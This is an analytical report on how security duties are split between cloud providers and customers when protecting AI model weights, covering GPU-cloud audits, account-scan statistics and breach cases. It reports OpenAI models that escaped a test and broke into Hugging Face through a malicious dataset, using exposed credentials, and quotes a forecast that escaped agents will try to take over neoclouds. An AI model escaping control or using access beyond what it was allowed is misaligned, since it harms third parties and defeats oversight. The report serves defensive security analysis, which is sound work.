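Microsoft's argument is sound for the scripts, because anyone who can rewrite the code a machine runs can control what that machine does. Daniel Grzelak, of the security company Plerion, takes a similar view of SageMaker in *Privilege escalation with SageMaker and there's more hiding in execution roles*. AWS checks whether a user may assign a role when the user configures a notebook, but not when somebody later changes its startup script, so a person who isn't allowed to assign the role can still run code under it by changing the script.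 Grzelak doubts that this is a vulnerability and advises customers to treat permission to change startup code as permission to use the role.

Orca Security has the better argument about single sign-on, because the customer never decided to give a machine the full rights of the person who created it. Google's position on the Viewer role is even harder to defend. Shparaga and Hasson report that Google considered the services "working as intended" and passed the findings to its product team. Few customers would expect a role called Viewer to include root access, though Google could argue that a person allowed to view a cluster should be trusted with what it runs.

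Whether a provider classes a behaviour as a bug or as intended affects who has to fix it. If the provider accepts that it is a bug, it can repair it for everyone, or at least release an update. If it calls the behaviour intended, customers have to discover the problem and change their own settings, often without a public vulnerability record to alert them. Microsoft's snapshots and Amazon's narrower roles show that providers can fix much of such problems themselves, even while maintaining that nothing was wrong.

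### What this means for frontier models

These studies have limited relevance to the main training runs of frontier models, because the largest labs mostly rent bare-metal or dedicated clusters and run their own job schedulers, so they choose the identities their jobs run under. They can still make the same mistake. Aqua Security found that Ray's standard setup on AWS created a role with full access to every storage bucket in the account, and a team can use Ray without a managed platform. OpenAI addresses this problem by giving each research job only the permissions it needs.

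The findings matter more for fine-tuning. A company that adapts a model on a managed platform may store the result as an adapter, which is much smaller than the model and quicker to copy. A thief also needs the underlying model to use the adapter, but if that model is open, anyone can download it, so the thief only has to steal the adapter.

Evaluation carries a different risk, because researchers often load outside models to compare with their own. Unit 42 recommends keeping development and testing separate from production, and letting very few people deploy models in a project that holds sensitive ones. A custom account helps, but Google Cloud still uses its own service agent to reach storage when Vertex AI performs batch inference, which runs a model on a large set of inputs at once.

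Frontier weights are most likely to be on a managed platform when they are being served, because labs such as Anthropic also offer their models through the large clouds. None of the researchers reported copying a frontier lab's model, and a provider may isolate such models more strictly than those its ordinary customers upload. Still, the studies give labs good reason to ask which identities can read the served weights, and whether a customer's code ever runs under one of those identities.

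A thief with a stolen token could also bypass the limits that labs place on data leaving their clusters. They could request files directly from the storage service using another machine, so the data would never pass through the cluster's restricted connection. Anthropic's rule rejecting privileged requests from unapproved networks could stop this if it covers the storage that holds the weights.

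## Audits of running GPU clusters and surveys of cloud customers

Experiments show how a boundary can fail, but not how often it fails on the machines that customers rent. In 2026, SemiAnalysis tested GPU clusters from 25 providers, which came closer to measuring this on the provider's side. On the customer's side, the best evidence comes from security companies that scan thousands of cloud accounts and from Google's records of how intruders got in.

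### The ClusterMAX tests

ClusterMAX is SemiAnalysis's rating of GPU clouds. Between April and July 2026, Nanos and colleagues tested 32 clusters that providers supplied for its third edition. They also looked in less depth at many companies that rent out only bare metal or single-GPU virtual machines.

A program listed the software versions on each cluster and compared them with the minimum safe ones, which SemiAnalysis compiles daily from manufacturers' public bulletins. The testers also looked for configuration mistakes visible from inside their own machines. They interviewed providers and their customers about things a tenant can't see, such as how a provider manages firmware.

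The team reports only flaws that were already public, some for more than three years, and did not search for new ones. AI models helped with the work, but the strongest closed models refused many requests, so the team wrote most of its test code by hand or with open models. An attacker could have done the same without secret knowledge or special access to AI.

The testers used two tenants of their own to demonstrate mistakes that might let one tenant run code in another's environment. In other tests, they saw information about real customers, including banks, telecoms companies, universities and AI labs.

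| Part of the cloud | Provider's mistake | What a tenant could reach | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network fabric, first cluster | Left the default partition active | 532 hostnames and endpoints | By the end of 2025, according to the provider |
| Network fabric, second cluster | Put the tenant's machines in the default partition and left out a protective key | 80 nodes | Before the main tests could run |
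| Monitoring | Gave one tenant's dashboard a key to everybody's data | Every tenant's metrics and logs | Within a week |
| Kubernetes control plane | Shared it between tenants and ran software more than two years old | Another tenant's credentials and containers | After a few months |
| Container toolkit | Supplied a version with a published flaw | Root on the surrounding virtual machine, at several providers | Within 90 days |
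| DPU | Left it open to the host | The DPU, on at least one host | Within 90 days |

The providers were responsible for all six mistakes. Their responsibility is least obvious for the toolkit, because NVIDIA created the flaw and customers often decide when to update, but the providers had supplied machines with the old version already installed.

### What one tenant could see of another

InfiniBand fabrics separate tenants with partition keys, and a machine should see only the machines that share its key. A default partition can include every machine, so the provider has to close it. At one provider, the testers' cluster had its own partition, but the default one was still active. A standard diagnostic command listed 532 hostnames and endpoints, some belonging to other customers and some to the provider's internal systems. The testers stopped there and told the provider to delete the default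 key.

This result probably predates the 2026 tests. SemiAnalysis had already published a finding about visible endpoints from a test it completed in November 2025. That provider's marketing team twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or soften the finding, and said engineers had fixed the keys by the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis corrected the month of the test and kept the finding.

On the second cluster, the testers could see 80 nodes but couldn't get their own four to contact one another over the fabric. The provider hadn't set the key that stops a rogue machine from changing the network's settings. The provider said it had rushed delivery and hadn't finished commissioning the cluster. It also confirmed that one of its infrastructure keys gave root access to every machine. Anyone who stole that key could have read whatever a customer kept in memory across the cluster, including model weights.

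The testers' monitoring dashboard first showed them another tenant's machine. After reporting this, they found that the key the dashboard used gave access to every tenant's metrics and logs, because the provider separated tenants only in what the dashboard displayed. Those tenants included the national intelligence agency of a country with one of the ten largest economies.

The exposed data covered GPU use, project names, container names and the space used in each directory. A thief could use it to find which machines hold a large training run and where its checkpoints are. A tenant can't fix the provider's key, but it can keep the names of unreleased models out of its project and directory names.

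In the Kubernetes case, the provider used vCluster, software that gives each tenant what looks like a separate cluster. vCluster's documentation recommends separate machines for each tenant, but this provider put tenants on shared ones. It also did not block traffic between tenants by default, and it left the program that manages containers on each node reachable from the internet. The testers found three possible routes into another tenant's environment and built a working demonstration of one in an afternoon.

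Another tenant was a company that sells access to open models. An intruder could have read its users' prompts and perhaps altered the answers, which is dangerous when the user is a coding agent that runs the commands it receives. The company's users had no contract with the cloud provider and may not have known which provider the company used.

### Old software

Software versions varied widely between providers. Microsoft's Azure, which SemiAnalysis rates Gold, passed checks on CUDA, Docker, the network cards' firmware and runc, the program that starts containers. An unnamed provider rated Bronze, two tiers lower, failed all four. Its version of Docker still had the container escape flaw CVE-2026-41567.

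Azure's NVIDIA driver was out of date on both Kubernetes and Slurm, a widely used job scheduler. This supports the earlier evidence that responsibility for the GPU driver is unusually easy to overlook. Only a handful of the neoclouds had an automated system for following security bulletins.

A version check shows that a known flaw is present, but not that an attacker could reach it, and the provider may have turned off the vulnerable feature. The toolkit result is stronger evidence because the testers escaped from containers.

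### How providers responded

SemiAnalysis gave each provider 90 days to fix the security problems it found. All of them met the deadline, although in some cases the only evidence of a fix is the provider's written assurance. When providers were slow, unresponsive or openly hostile, SemiAnalysis told their investors and their current and prospective customers, and it says this worked every time. An ordinary tenant with the same complaint would have much less leverage.

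Outside researchers also have little reason to report flaws to neoclouds. Nanos and colleagues know of only one neocloud, Together, that pays for such reports, while the others offer at most a contact address.

The findings caught the attention of Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. In a post reproduced in *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026), he wrote that he expects the next AI agents that escape control to try to take over a neocloud so that they can run more copies of themselves. He called on neoclouds to strengthen their security and on companies with strong cyber models to help them.

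CoreWeave shows that a neocloud can avoid most of these mistakes. In *CoreWeave*, a review for the previous edition, Nanos, Nishball and Patel describe a separate partition key for each tenant and a clean restart of every machine before the next tenant receives it. CoreWeave also turns off both internal channels between a server's host and its BMC. Its staff need the customer's approval for privileged access, and it logs their keystrokes. This approval rule is stricter than CoreWeave's published terms, which make an exception for "critical operations", so a lab would be wise to have the rule written into its contract.

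Experienced users told the reviewers that CoreWeave's security restrictions blocked common tools for measuring performance, and some had found awkward ways around the restrictions. Much of the review seems to rest on CoreWeave's own account of its systems, which is weaker evidence than the cluster tests.

### What the audit can't measure

Nanos and colleagues report problems at "several providers" or "at least one host", but don't say how many of the 32 clusters had each one. Their findings show that the problems exist, but readers can't calculate a failure rate from them. Most of the providers are also unnamed, so a lab can't tell whether its own was among them.

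The sample isn't random either. A provider might lend a rater its best-prepared cluster, which would make the results look too good. The unfinished cluster with 80 visible nodes suggests that results can also look too bad if a provider lends a cluster before it is ready.

SemiAnalysis sells research on the industry and gains attention from alarming results, while providers benefit from good ratings. CoreWeave's *SemiAnalysis’s Platinum ClusterMAX™ Rating* advertises the company's top rating alongside a conversation with SemiAnalysis's founder. These interests are a reason for caution about the rankings, but they matter less for the individual findings, which came from direct tests and which the providers had a chance to dispute. SemiAnalysis also judges each provider against its peers, so a high rating doesn't mean that a provider meets a fixed standard of security.

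Several of the most serious findings involved the monitoring system, the management keys and the network fabric. A frontier lab may share these with other customers even when it rents a dedicated cluster.

### Old keys, open storage and broad permissions

Several companies scan cloud customers' accounts for mistakes in the parts of security that customers are responsible for. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), published in November, uses data from thousands of organisations that buy its monitoring products. The *2026 Cloud Security Index* (Andrew, 2026) analysed 3,000 organisations over the year to July 2026 for Intruder, which sells security scanning.

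A long-lived key is a credential that works until somebody revokes it, unlike the temporary tokens that a cloud platform gives to its jobs. Such keys get copied into code and onto laptops, and older ones have had more time to leak. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of accounts with keys more than three years old rose from 20% to 30% for Amazon user accounts and from about 17% to 29% for Google service accounts. Datadog (2025) found keys over a year old on 59% of Amazon user accounts and 55% of Google service accounts.

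| Problem | AWS | Azure | Google Cloud | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key more than three years old | 30% of user accounts | 13% of applications | 29% of service accounts | Datadog |
| Keys not replaced regularly | 71% | 67%, storage keys | 31%, service accounts | Andrew |
| Excessive permissions | 83% | Outside the top ten | 53% | Andrew |
| Weak protection against public storage | 81% | 36% | Outside the top ten | Andrew |
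| At least one exposed service | 76% | 64% | 8% | Andrew |

Andrew's figures count accounts with at least one example of a problem, so a large company with a single bad setting among thousands counts the same as one with many. On AWS, 81% of accounts hadn't turned on the account-wide block on public access, but their individual storage buckets could still be private. On Azure, 36% allowed public access to stored files, but those files may not have been sensitive.

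The excessive permissions are more worrying for anyone storing weights. On AWS, 83% of accounts had a policy that would let a user gain further privileges. Weak control of accounts and permissions was also more common in larger organisations, affecting 87% of those with up to 250 employees and 98% of those with more than 10,000, while most other problems became rarer with size.

A stolen key does less harm if the cloud rejects requests from unfamiliar networks or accounts, as Anthropic's rule on privileged requests does. Datadog calls such a restriction a data perimeter and found that 55% of organisations on AWS had one, up from 40% a year earlier. Most apply it to individual storage buckets. Only 2.3% use the main type of policy that covers many accounts at once, so a checkpoint copied to a new bucket could easily be outside the perimeter.

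Customers also have more to patch. Datadog found that the median cloud service had four high-severity or critical flaws in its software libraries in February 2026 and 16 in November. It attributes the rise to AI models that find flaws. Customers who could keep up by patching monthly may now need to patch more often.

Both companies measured their own customers, who may be more careful than average or may have bought the product because they had security problems. Neither gives separate figures for AI labs or GPU clusters. Andrew's article gives conflicting figures for Google Cloud's rate of misconfigured services, 68% in the text and 37% in a table.

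Customers' carelessness alone cannot explain such large differences between providers. Andrew attributes part of the gap in exposed services to Google Cloud's safer defaults, though different kinds of customers may also choose different clouds. In a clearer example from Datadog, Azure creates long-lived keys by default for its AI services, and 97% of organisations leave them in place. Only 17% use that kind of key on Amazon Bedrock, a comparable service.

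### How intruders get in

Common mistakes don't necessarily cause the most break-ins. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) gives the initial causes of incidents on its platform in 2025.

| Initial cause | January to June 2025 | July to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in software run by customers | 2.9% | 44.5% |
| Weak or missing credentials | 47.1% | 27.2% |
| Misconfiguration | 29.4% | 21% |
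| Exposed interfaces | 11.8% | 4.9% |

Datadog quotes the 44.5% figure but wrongly dates it to the first half of 2026. Google Cloud believes its safer defaults closed the easier routes and drove attackers towards software flaws. That may be partly right, but attackers also had two very useful new flaws to exploit. They were using one of them to install cryptocurrency miners about 48 hours after it became public.

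The jump from 2.9% to 44.5% may also exaggerate the change. Google Cloud gives the same 2.9% for one type of software flaw alone, so it may have counted the category more narrowly in the first half. It describes the data as a subset of what it observed and doesn't give the number of incidents. All four percentages for the first half fit a sample of 34 incidents or a multiple of 34.

The same publication also includes figures from Mandiant, Google's incident response business, that show a different leading cause. Mandiant investigates attacks on all the major clouds and on software that companies use online. In its cases from the second half of 2025, 83% began with an identity problem, such as a stolen password or an employee tricked over the phone. Misconfiguration accounted for 7% and software flaws for 2%.

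The two sets probably differ because they cover different attacks. Google Cloud's set includes attacks by opportunistic criminals who want free computing power, while companies tend to hire Mandiant after a serious incident. Mandiant's cases are the better guide for a lab worried about its weights, since the attackers were after data in 73% of them. They also support OpenAI's and Anthropic's emphasis on employees' accounts.

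### Whether customers know their share

Surveys suggest that many customers misunderstand how security responsibilities are divided, but most of these surveys are old, small or paid for by companies that sell security products. Barracuda, a security vendor, surveyed 550 IT decision makers in Europe, the Middle East and Africa and concluded that many buyers expected the provider to take care of everything (AWSInsider, 2017). In 2019, the security company Thales commissioned the Ponemon Institute to survey more than 3,000 IT and security practitioners in eight countries, and only 31% of organisations considered it their own job to protect data in the cloud (FutureCIO, *Organizations are failing to protect sensitive data in the cloud*).

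More recently, the trade publication Dark Reading surveyed 131 IT and security professionals for the security company OPSWAT, in partnership with F5. Only 49% were familiar with the shared-responsibility model, according to IT Brew's *More than half of IT professionals aren’t familiar with the shared responsibility* (2024). Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. A director at OPSWAT reasonably suggested that respondents might know the idea without knowing its name.

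Customers seem to care about shared responsibility for security when choosing a provider, according to *The State of Cloud Security* (Marks and Marsh, 2025), which is based on a survey of 370 decision makers in the United States and Canada for the research firm Omdia. But a company can understand its share of the responsibility and still fail to assign the work internally. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that responsibility for security policy is typically spread over at least four teams.

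A more useful survey would ask customers who is responsible for each task on a list and compare their answers with their provider's documentation. A lab's engineers might know the term "shared responsibility" well and still be wrong about who patches the GPU driver or who logs reads of a checkpoint. For several services, the documentation wouldn't settle who is responsible.

### Gartner's 99%

The most quoted statistic on this subject is a forecast by the research firm Gartner: "Through 2025, 99% of cloud security failures will be the customer’s fault" (Panetta, 2019, *Is the Cloud Secure?*).

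Gartner has repeatedly forecast the share of cloud security failures that will be the customer's fault. Gartner (2015) predicted 95% through 2020, and Gartner (2018) predicted at least 95% through 2022. Palo Alto Networks' *Cloud Security Posture Management Insight* quotes another version, at least 99% through 2023, to promote products that find customers' mistakes. In June 2026, an article on the Cloud Security Alliance's website was still using the version that ran through 2025.

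Gartner published no data or method with its 99% forecast. In 2015, it said only that provider flaws had caused a small percentage of the security incidents affecting companies in the cloud. The forecast was partly meant to reassure, since Panetta warns executives in the article not to let exaggerated fears keep them out of the cloud.

Google Cloud's figures come close to the forecast. Its four main causes for the second half of 2025 account for 97.6% of incidents, and the customer is responsible for all four under Google's division of tasks. But Google Cloud was classifying incidents on its own platform, and its categories describe how attackers entered customers' environments. A failure like the shared monitoring key, which exposes tenants without anyone entering their accounts, doesn't clearly fit any of them.

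Mandiant's cases are harder to divide between the cloud provider and the customer. In 21% of them, the attacker came through another company that the customer trusted, for example by stealing the tokens that connected a chat product to the customer's sales database. The customer had approved that connection but hadn't lost the tokens. Blaming the customer for these cases is a judgment call, and if they aren't counted that way, the customer's share can't reach 99%.

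The result also depends on what counts as one failure. Suppose 100 customers each leak a key, and a provider misconfigures a monitoring system, exposing another 100 customers. Customers caused 100 of the 101 failures, or 99%, but the provider is responsible for half of the 200 affected customers.

A deeper problem is that the provider decides which tasks are the customer's, and fault is assigned according to that division. If a thief used one of the keys that Azure creates by default, the incident would normally count against the customer for leaving the key active. If Microsoft stopped creating those keys, the same customers would cause fewer failures without having learned anything. A provider can also increase the customer's share of the blame by making the customer responsible for another task. The 99% figure therefore can't be evidence that the division is fair or sensible, because fault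 is defined by that division.

The forecast is a particularly poor guide to GPU clouds. Gartner was writing about ordinary companies on large public clouds, while the ClusterMAX testers, using only public information, found serious mistakes by providers. Neither those tests nor the scans of customers' accounts show which side causes more thefts, since each examined only one side. The chain of rentals makes blame even harder to assign. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) lists a recent breach at the AI model-serving company Fireworks that affected Cursor, Notion and Uber. Fireworks is the provider to those companies, but it is also a customer on any servers it rents.

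In Security Boulevard's *Is Your Fate In the Cloud?* (2021), Anton Chuvakin, a former industry analyst, accepted the 99% figure because it matched his experience, but drew the opposite lesson from it. He argued that if nearly every failure happens on the customer's side, something is wrong with the arrangement, because cloud providers have more money, knowledge and staff for difficult security problems than their customers do. His argument is weaker for a frontier lab, which may have better security engineers than the neocloud it rents from. It is strongest for tasks such as securing firmware and setting default permissions, where the provider can fix a problem once for every customer.

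## Breaches that began on the customer's side

Breach reports trace an intruder's route through real systems, so they can show what the cloud provider and the customer each did and could have done differently. In the best-documented cases, the intruder got in through something the customer controlled, such as a firewall setting or a password. The intruders mostly took personal and commercial data rather than model weights, but they used valid credentials to do it, and an intruder could take stored model checkpoints in the same way.

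### Capital One, 2019

Capital One, a US bank that rented servers from AWS, lost personal data on about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. The data included about 140,000 Social Security numbers and 80,000 linked bank account numbers, according to National Law Review's *Capital One Settles with Bank Regulator for $80M for Data Breach*. The FBI arrested an engineer who had worked at AWS in 2015 and 2016.

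The intruder got in through a firewall that the bank had installed and misconfigured. The mistake allowed a server-side request forgery, in which an outsider makes a server send a request on their behalf. AWS provides a service that gives temporary credentials to programs on a rented machine. Because the forged request came from the bank's rented machine, the service returned credentials, and the intruder used them to read the bank's storage.

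AWS's shared-responsibility model makes customers responsible for firewall settings and permissions. In an August 2019 letter quoted in CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services*, Stephen Schmidt, then AWS's chief security officer, blamed the Capital One breach on the firewall and on permissions that were "likely broader than intended". He said that the forged request used in the attack wasn't the main cause.

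The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined Capital One $80 million, or about 75 cents for each person affected. According to OCC (2020), the bank had failed to assess the risks properly before it moved to the cloud and then failed to correct the problems in time. CIO Dive reported that the Federal Reserve gave the bank's board 90 days to submit a plan for better risk management. Cleary Gottlieb's *OCC Imposes $80 Million Penalty in Connection With Bank Data Breach* (2020) calls the fine the first significant penalty on a bank over a data breach. The OCC was judging the bank's risk management, so the fine doesn't settle whether Amazon also contributed to the breach.

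US senators Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate Amazon over the Capital One breach and wrote that the company "shares some responsibility" for the theft, according to *Wyden and Warren to FTC*, from Wyden's office. Google had included mandatory protections against forged requests since 2013, and Microsoft since 2017. Wyden's office also released an August 2018 email that appeared to warn Amazon about the weakness, along with Amazon's promise to look into it, according to BloombergQuint's *Senators Ask FTC to Probe Amazon Actions in Capital One Breach*.

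Amazon called the letter "baseless and a publicity attempt from opportunistic politicians". It argued that the intruder already had enough access to use other methods, and that AWS gave customers clear guidance and sold a firewall that could block such requests. The FTC confirmed only that it had received the senators' letter.

Amazon was right that the bank's mistake came first, but this doesn't answer the senators' point. Capital One could have protected itself by correcting one firewall or narrowing one set of permissions, while Amazon could have protected every customer with a similar firewall mistake by changing one service. Its two main rivals had already made such a change, and Amazon later did too. The intruder might still have got in after that change, but only by finding another method.

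Before the FTC letter, Wyden had argued more broadly that if several organisations make similar configuration errors, it is time to ask whether the technology itself should be safer (Finextra, *US lawmakers intensify questioning over Capital One data breach*, 2019). Prosecutors alleged that the same person had taken data from more than 30 other companies. That would support his argument if the alleged thefts used the same weakness, but Schmidt wrote that AWS knew of no other "noteworthy" cases of customers being attacked this way.

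### Snowflake's customers, 2024

Snowflake runs a cloud data warehouse, where companies store and analyse large sets of records. In spring 2024, a criminal group copied data from many Snowflake customers, demanded money and advertised the data for sale. The victims included the bank Santander and the ticket seller Ticketmaster, according to Computer Weekly's *More than 160 Snowflake customers hit in targeted data theft spree*.

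The group logged in with stolen passwords. Malware had collected most of them from computers outside Snowflake's systems, and some dated back to November 2020. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Mandiant found that the thefts had three things in common: the accounts had no second login factor, the stolen passwords still worked, and the customers hadn't limited logins to trusted networks.

Mandiant counted more than 100 Snowflake customers whose accounts the group had entered. Mandiant and Snowflake notified about 165 customers that they were potentially exposed. SecurityWeek's *Snowflake Attacks* gives 165 as the number affected, without separating customers whose accounts were entered from those only potentially exposed. Snowflake had 9,822 customers at the time, so the group entered the accounts of at least 1% of them, and about 1.7% received a warning.

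Snowflake said nobody had breached its own environment or exploited a flaw in it, and Mandiant agreed. Mandiant was helping Snowflake investigate, so its finding isn't fully independent. Still, the attackers used passwords stolen years earlier from other companies' computers, which is strong evidence for the finding.

Snowflake left it to its customers to turn on multi-factor authentication and restrict network access, so the missing protections were on the customers' side. Any affected customer could have stopped the theft from its own account by changing an old password or turning on multi-factor authentication. Snowflake could have stopped nearly all of the thefts by requiring multi-factor authentication. After the attacks, it said it was "developing a plan to require" it, according to CyberScoop.

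Snowflake's claim that its platform wasn't breached is accurate but incomplete. The platform worked as designed, but that design let someone on an unfamiliar network log in with a password more than three years old.

### Hugging Face and an open sandbox on Modal, 2026

In July 2026, an intruder read a limited set of Hugging Face's internal datasets and took several credentials, including cloud and cluster credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. When it published the disclosure, it was still checking whether partners or customers had lost data.

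OpenAI models that had escaped from a test broke into Hugging Face by uploading a malicious dataset, which caused Hugging Face's processing software to run their code. Hugging Face was responsible for that software and has since fixed it.

The models ran the attack from Modal, a cloud company that runs customers' code in isolated environments called sandboxes. A Modal customer had published an application that let anyone on the internet run code without logging in. Hugging Face described this sandbox as the base for the entire campaign, according to Claims Journal (2026). Axios reported a link between the application and CyberGym, a benchmark for AI hacking skills, so the application may have been a test system that nobody thought needed protection.

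Modal considers the customer responsible. Akshat Bubna, its chief technology officer, told Fortune (2026) that the platform "was not compromised in any way". Modal says the intruder's code stayed inside the customer's container and did not affect other customers' work. Modal lets customers open a sandbox to the public without a login, but says this is "never the default".

Modal's defence is stronger than Snowflake's because Modal's customer had to choose open access, whereas a Snowflake account lacked a second factor until somebody turned one on. Modal could still have made that choice less dangerous, for example by blocking outbound traffic from any sandbox that accepts code without a login. It recommends that customers restrict this traffic. A compulsory block would interfere with some public demonstrations, but an application that only compiles and tests code could often run without internet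 access.

The breach also harmed Hugging Face, which had no part in how Modal and its customer divided responsibility for security. The customer who left the sandbox open had much less to lose than Hugging Face.

OpenAI later found that, in a few cases, its models had used account credentials that people had left exposed online. The models relayed traffic through one account and stored data in another.

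### A leaked key and a script that looked for a checkpoint, 2025

On 28 November 2025, an intruder took over an AWS account that a company used partly for AI work. In *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*, Brucato and Clark (2026) report that the intruder copied passwords and other secrets, code, logs and internal files. Brucato and Clark work for Sysdig, which sells software for detecting such attacks.

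One company left a working key in publicly readable storage, next to reference data for its AI models. The key belonged to a user with limited rights, but that user could change the code of an automated function that ran with administrator rights. Within eight minutes, an intruder had used the function to create a key for an administrator's account. Orca Security had shown the same weakness in job scripts on Azure.

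The intruder then ran several AI models at the company's expense and tried five times to start a large GPU server. AWS had none available, so the intruder started a smaller one at $32.77 an hour and shut it down after five minutes.

The intruder uploaded a script that would have set up such a server and copied a model checkpoint to it from storage. This is a rare but weak sign of an attacker looking for a checkpoint. Brucato and Clark think an AI model wrote the script, which also tries to download training code from a repository that doesn't exist. The checkpoint may not exist either, and Brucato and Clark don't report that anyone copied one.

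AWS's division of security duties made the customer responsible for the leaked key, the public storage and the permissions. AWS could have helped with the leaked key. Its keys have a recognisable format, so it could in principle search publicly readable storage for them and suspend any it finds. AWS would have found it harder to impose narrower permissions, because it can't easily tell which functions need administrator rights.

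Criminals use stolen AI credentials more often to run models, which security companies call LLMjacking, than to copy them. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) reports that Mandiant responded to multiple cases in 2026, some with fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day. *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that METR lost $600,000 in model credits over three weeks through one stolen key. Such a key lets its holder send prompts to a model but normally doesn't give access to the files that contain the weights. These cases show that criminals are looking for AI credentials, but not that they steal weights.

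### Fireworks AI and the keys its customers gave it, 2026

Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other companies, was breached twice in October 2026. It discovered the first breach on 6 October. A criminal group had stolen billing information and credentials that people and programs use to access accounts, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026).

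Some of Fireworks's customers had given it access to their own cloud storage, and *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) describes how the breach spread to them through that access. Uber had built a cloud environment for Fireworks, where an attacker used Fireworks's valid credentials to read driver's licence data without setting off Uber's alerts. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had given Fireworks a key to a storage bucket containing records of its coding agents' actions. Those records contained more credentials, which led to a tampered extension in Cursor's copy of a software marketplace.

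Fireworks was responsible for protecting the keys, while Uber and Cursor were responsible for deciding what the keys could access, for how long and from which networks. The cloud provider that stored the data had little chance to intervene because the requests it received came with valid keys. David advises companies to restrict each vendor's key to particular networks, which would stop a thief who used the key from elsewhere but not an intruder working from inside the vendor's own systems.

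The second break-in began on the provider's side on 23 October, when criminals attacked a cloud company that hosted Fireworks's research machines. The next day they used it to reach those machines and run their own job. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that Fireworks notified customers on 9 November. Greig lists datasets and "other AI-related data" among what the criminals reached.

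Seyfferth (2026) reports in *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen* that the break-in also affected model weights. Fireworks serves open models, which anyone can download, so a stolen copy of one would be worth little, but a version that a customer had fine-tuned on private data would be a real loss.

### The credential that opens the checkpoint store

Several credentials in a lab's training cluster could each give a thief the weights. The table matches them with the cases they most resemble. The last column lists measures the lab can usually take itself, though the provider's software has to enforce many of them.

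| Credential | How it opens the checkpoint store | Similar case | How the lab can limit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity of the training job | Reads the latest checkpoint when the run restarts | Capital One | Allow it to read only its own run's files, and only from the cluster |
| Researcher's login | Reads whatever the researcher may read | Snowflake | Require a hardware key and a second person's approval |
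| Cluster administrator's credential | Starts a new job under the training identity | Hugging Face | Keep the main run on a separate cluster with its own credentials |
| Key for an automated tool | Changes code that runs with broader rights | AWS account in 2025 | Treat permission to edit code as permission to use its identity |
| Key given to another company | Reads every file the lab has shared | Uber and Cursor | Set an expiry date and share only the files that company needs |

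The training job's identity is the hardest to protect, because the job needs standing permission to read and decrypt checkpoints. A lab could reduce this risk by letting the job write new checkpoints at any time but read old ones only while restarting. If a run failed eight times a day, as Meta's did, and took five minutes to load a checkpoint each time, the job could read checkpoints for 40 minutes a day instead of 24 hours. This protects only against someone who steals the job's credential and uses it elsewhere, because an intruder on the training machines can copy the weights from memory.

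The job that prepares training data and the job that trains the model should also have different identities. Hugging Face's intruder got in through a dataset, and frontier labs process enormous amounts of outside data. If the preparation job can't read checkpoints, a malicious file that takes it over doesn't immediately expose the weights. The lab also has to stop the job from reaching the rest of the machine, which may hold other credentials, as it did at Hugging Face.

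Even after making all these changes, the lab may still depend on credentials it doesn't hold, such as the cluster-wide root key that SemiAnalysis found at one provider. A customer can't make such a key expire sooner or limit where it works, and may not know it exists.

### How common such breaches are

Case reports can't show how often customers' mistakes lead to theft, partly because whether a theft becomes public depends on what was stolen. Many laws require companies to tell people when their personal data is stolen, so a theft like the one at Capital One almost always becomes public. Model weights aren't usually personal data, so a lab whose weights were stolen might tell only a regulator or its cloud provider, or nobody if it hadn't noticed the theft.

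Most reports also lack a denominator. Snowflake is a partial exception because its total number of customers is public, but the number without a second factor is missing. If 500 customers lacked one, the group entered the accounts of at least a fifth of them, but if 5,000 did, the share could be as low as 2%. Those shares would lead to very different estimates of how dangerous it was to go without a second factor.

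Whether a breach began on the customer's side can also depend on how far back an investigator looks. In November 2026, attackers ran up about $740,000 in AI charges using keys that belonged to customers of Railway, a hosting company. They had stolen the keys through an unknown flaw in Railway's own systems, according to TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000*. An AI company that saw only a valid key and a large bill could easily have concluded that its customer had been careless.

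Cloud keys sometimes leak through software that both the customer and the provider trust. A poisoned security scanner compromised LiteLLM, a package for connecting programs to AI models, and the package then exposed the cloud keys of companies that installed it. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* reports that more than 2,500 organisations were involved. A cloud provider would probably classify each case as a stolen customer credential, although the customer's only mistake was to install a widely used package.

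Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons* names stolen credentials and misconfiguration as the main ways attackers get into cloud environments. Most of these cases fit that finding, though Google's teams wouldn't necessarily see a theft from a neocloud's bare-metal cluster. The cases are better evidence of how one credential can defeat otherwise sound security than of how likely a particular lab is to lose its weights that way.

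## What customers can see and investigate after a breach

A lab that suspects someone has stolen its weights has to find out which account the thief used, what they copied and whether they still have access. On a rented cluster, the evidence is split between the lab, which has records from its own systems, and the provider, which has records from the layers underneath. Either may have kept too little to answer these questions.

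### Which evidence each side holds

The customer normally has the logs from its training code, its employees' accounts and any operating system it administers. The provider has the logs from the control plane, the hypervisor, the BMCs and the network fabric, along with records of what its own staff did. The table shows the usual division, which mostly depends on who runs each layer.

| Evidence | Bare metal | Managed Kubernetes | Managed platform |
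|---|---|---|---|
| Training job's own logs | Customer | Customer | Customer, usually through the provider's logging service |
| Logins and commands on the server | Customer | Customer for its containers; provider for the host | Provider |
| Changes to the cluster, such as new machines | Provider; customer can usually see them | Same | Same |
| Reads of checkpoints on local drives | Customer | Customer, if it records them | Provider |
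| Reads of checkpoints in object storage | Provider; customer can see them if it turns the log on | Same | Same |
| Hypervisor activity | No hypervisor | Provider, if there is a hypervisor | Provider |
| BMC, firmware and network fabric | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Access by provider's staff | Provider; a few share part of it | Same | Same |

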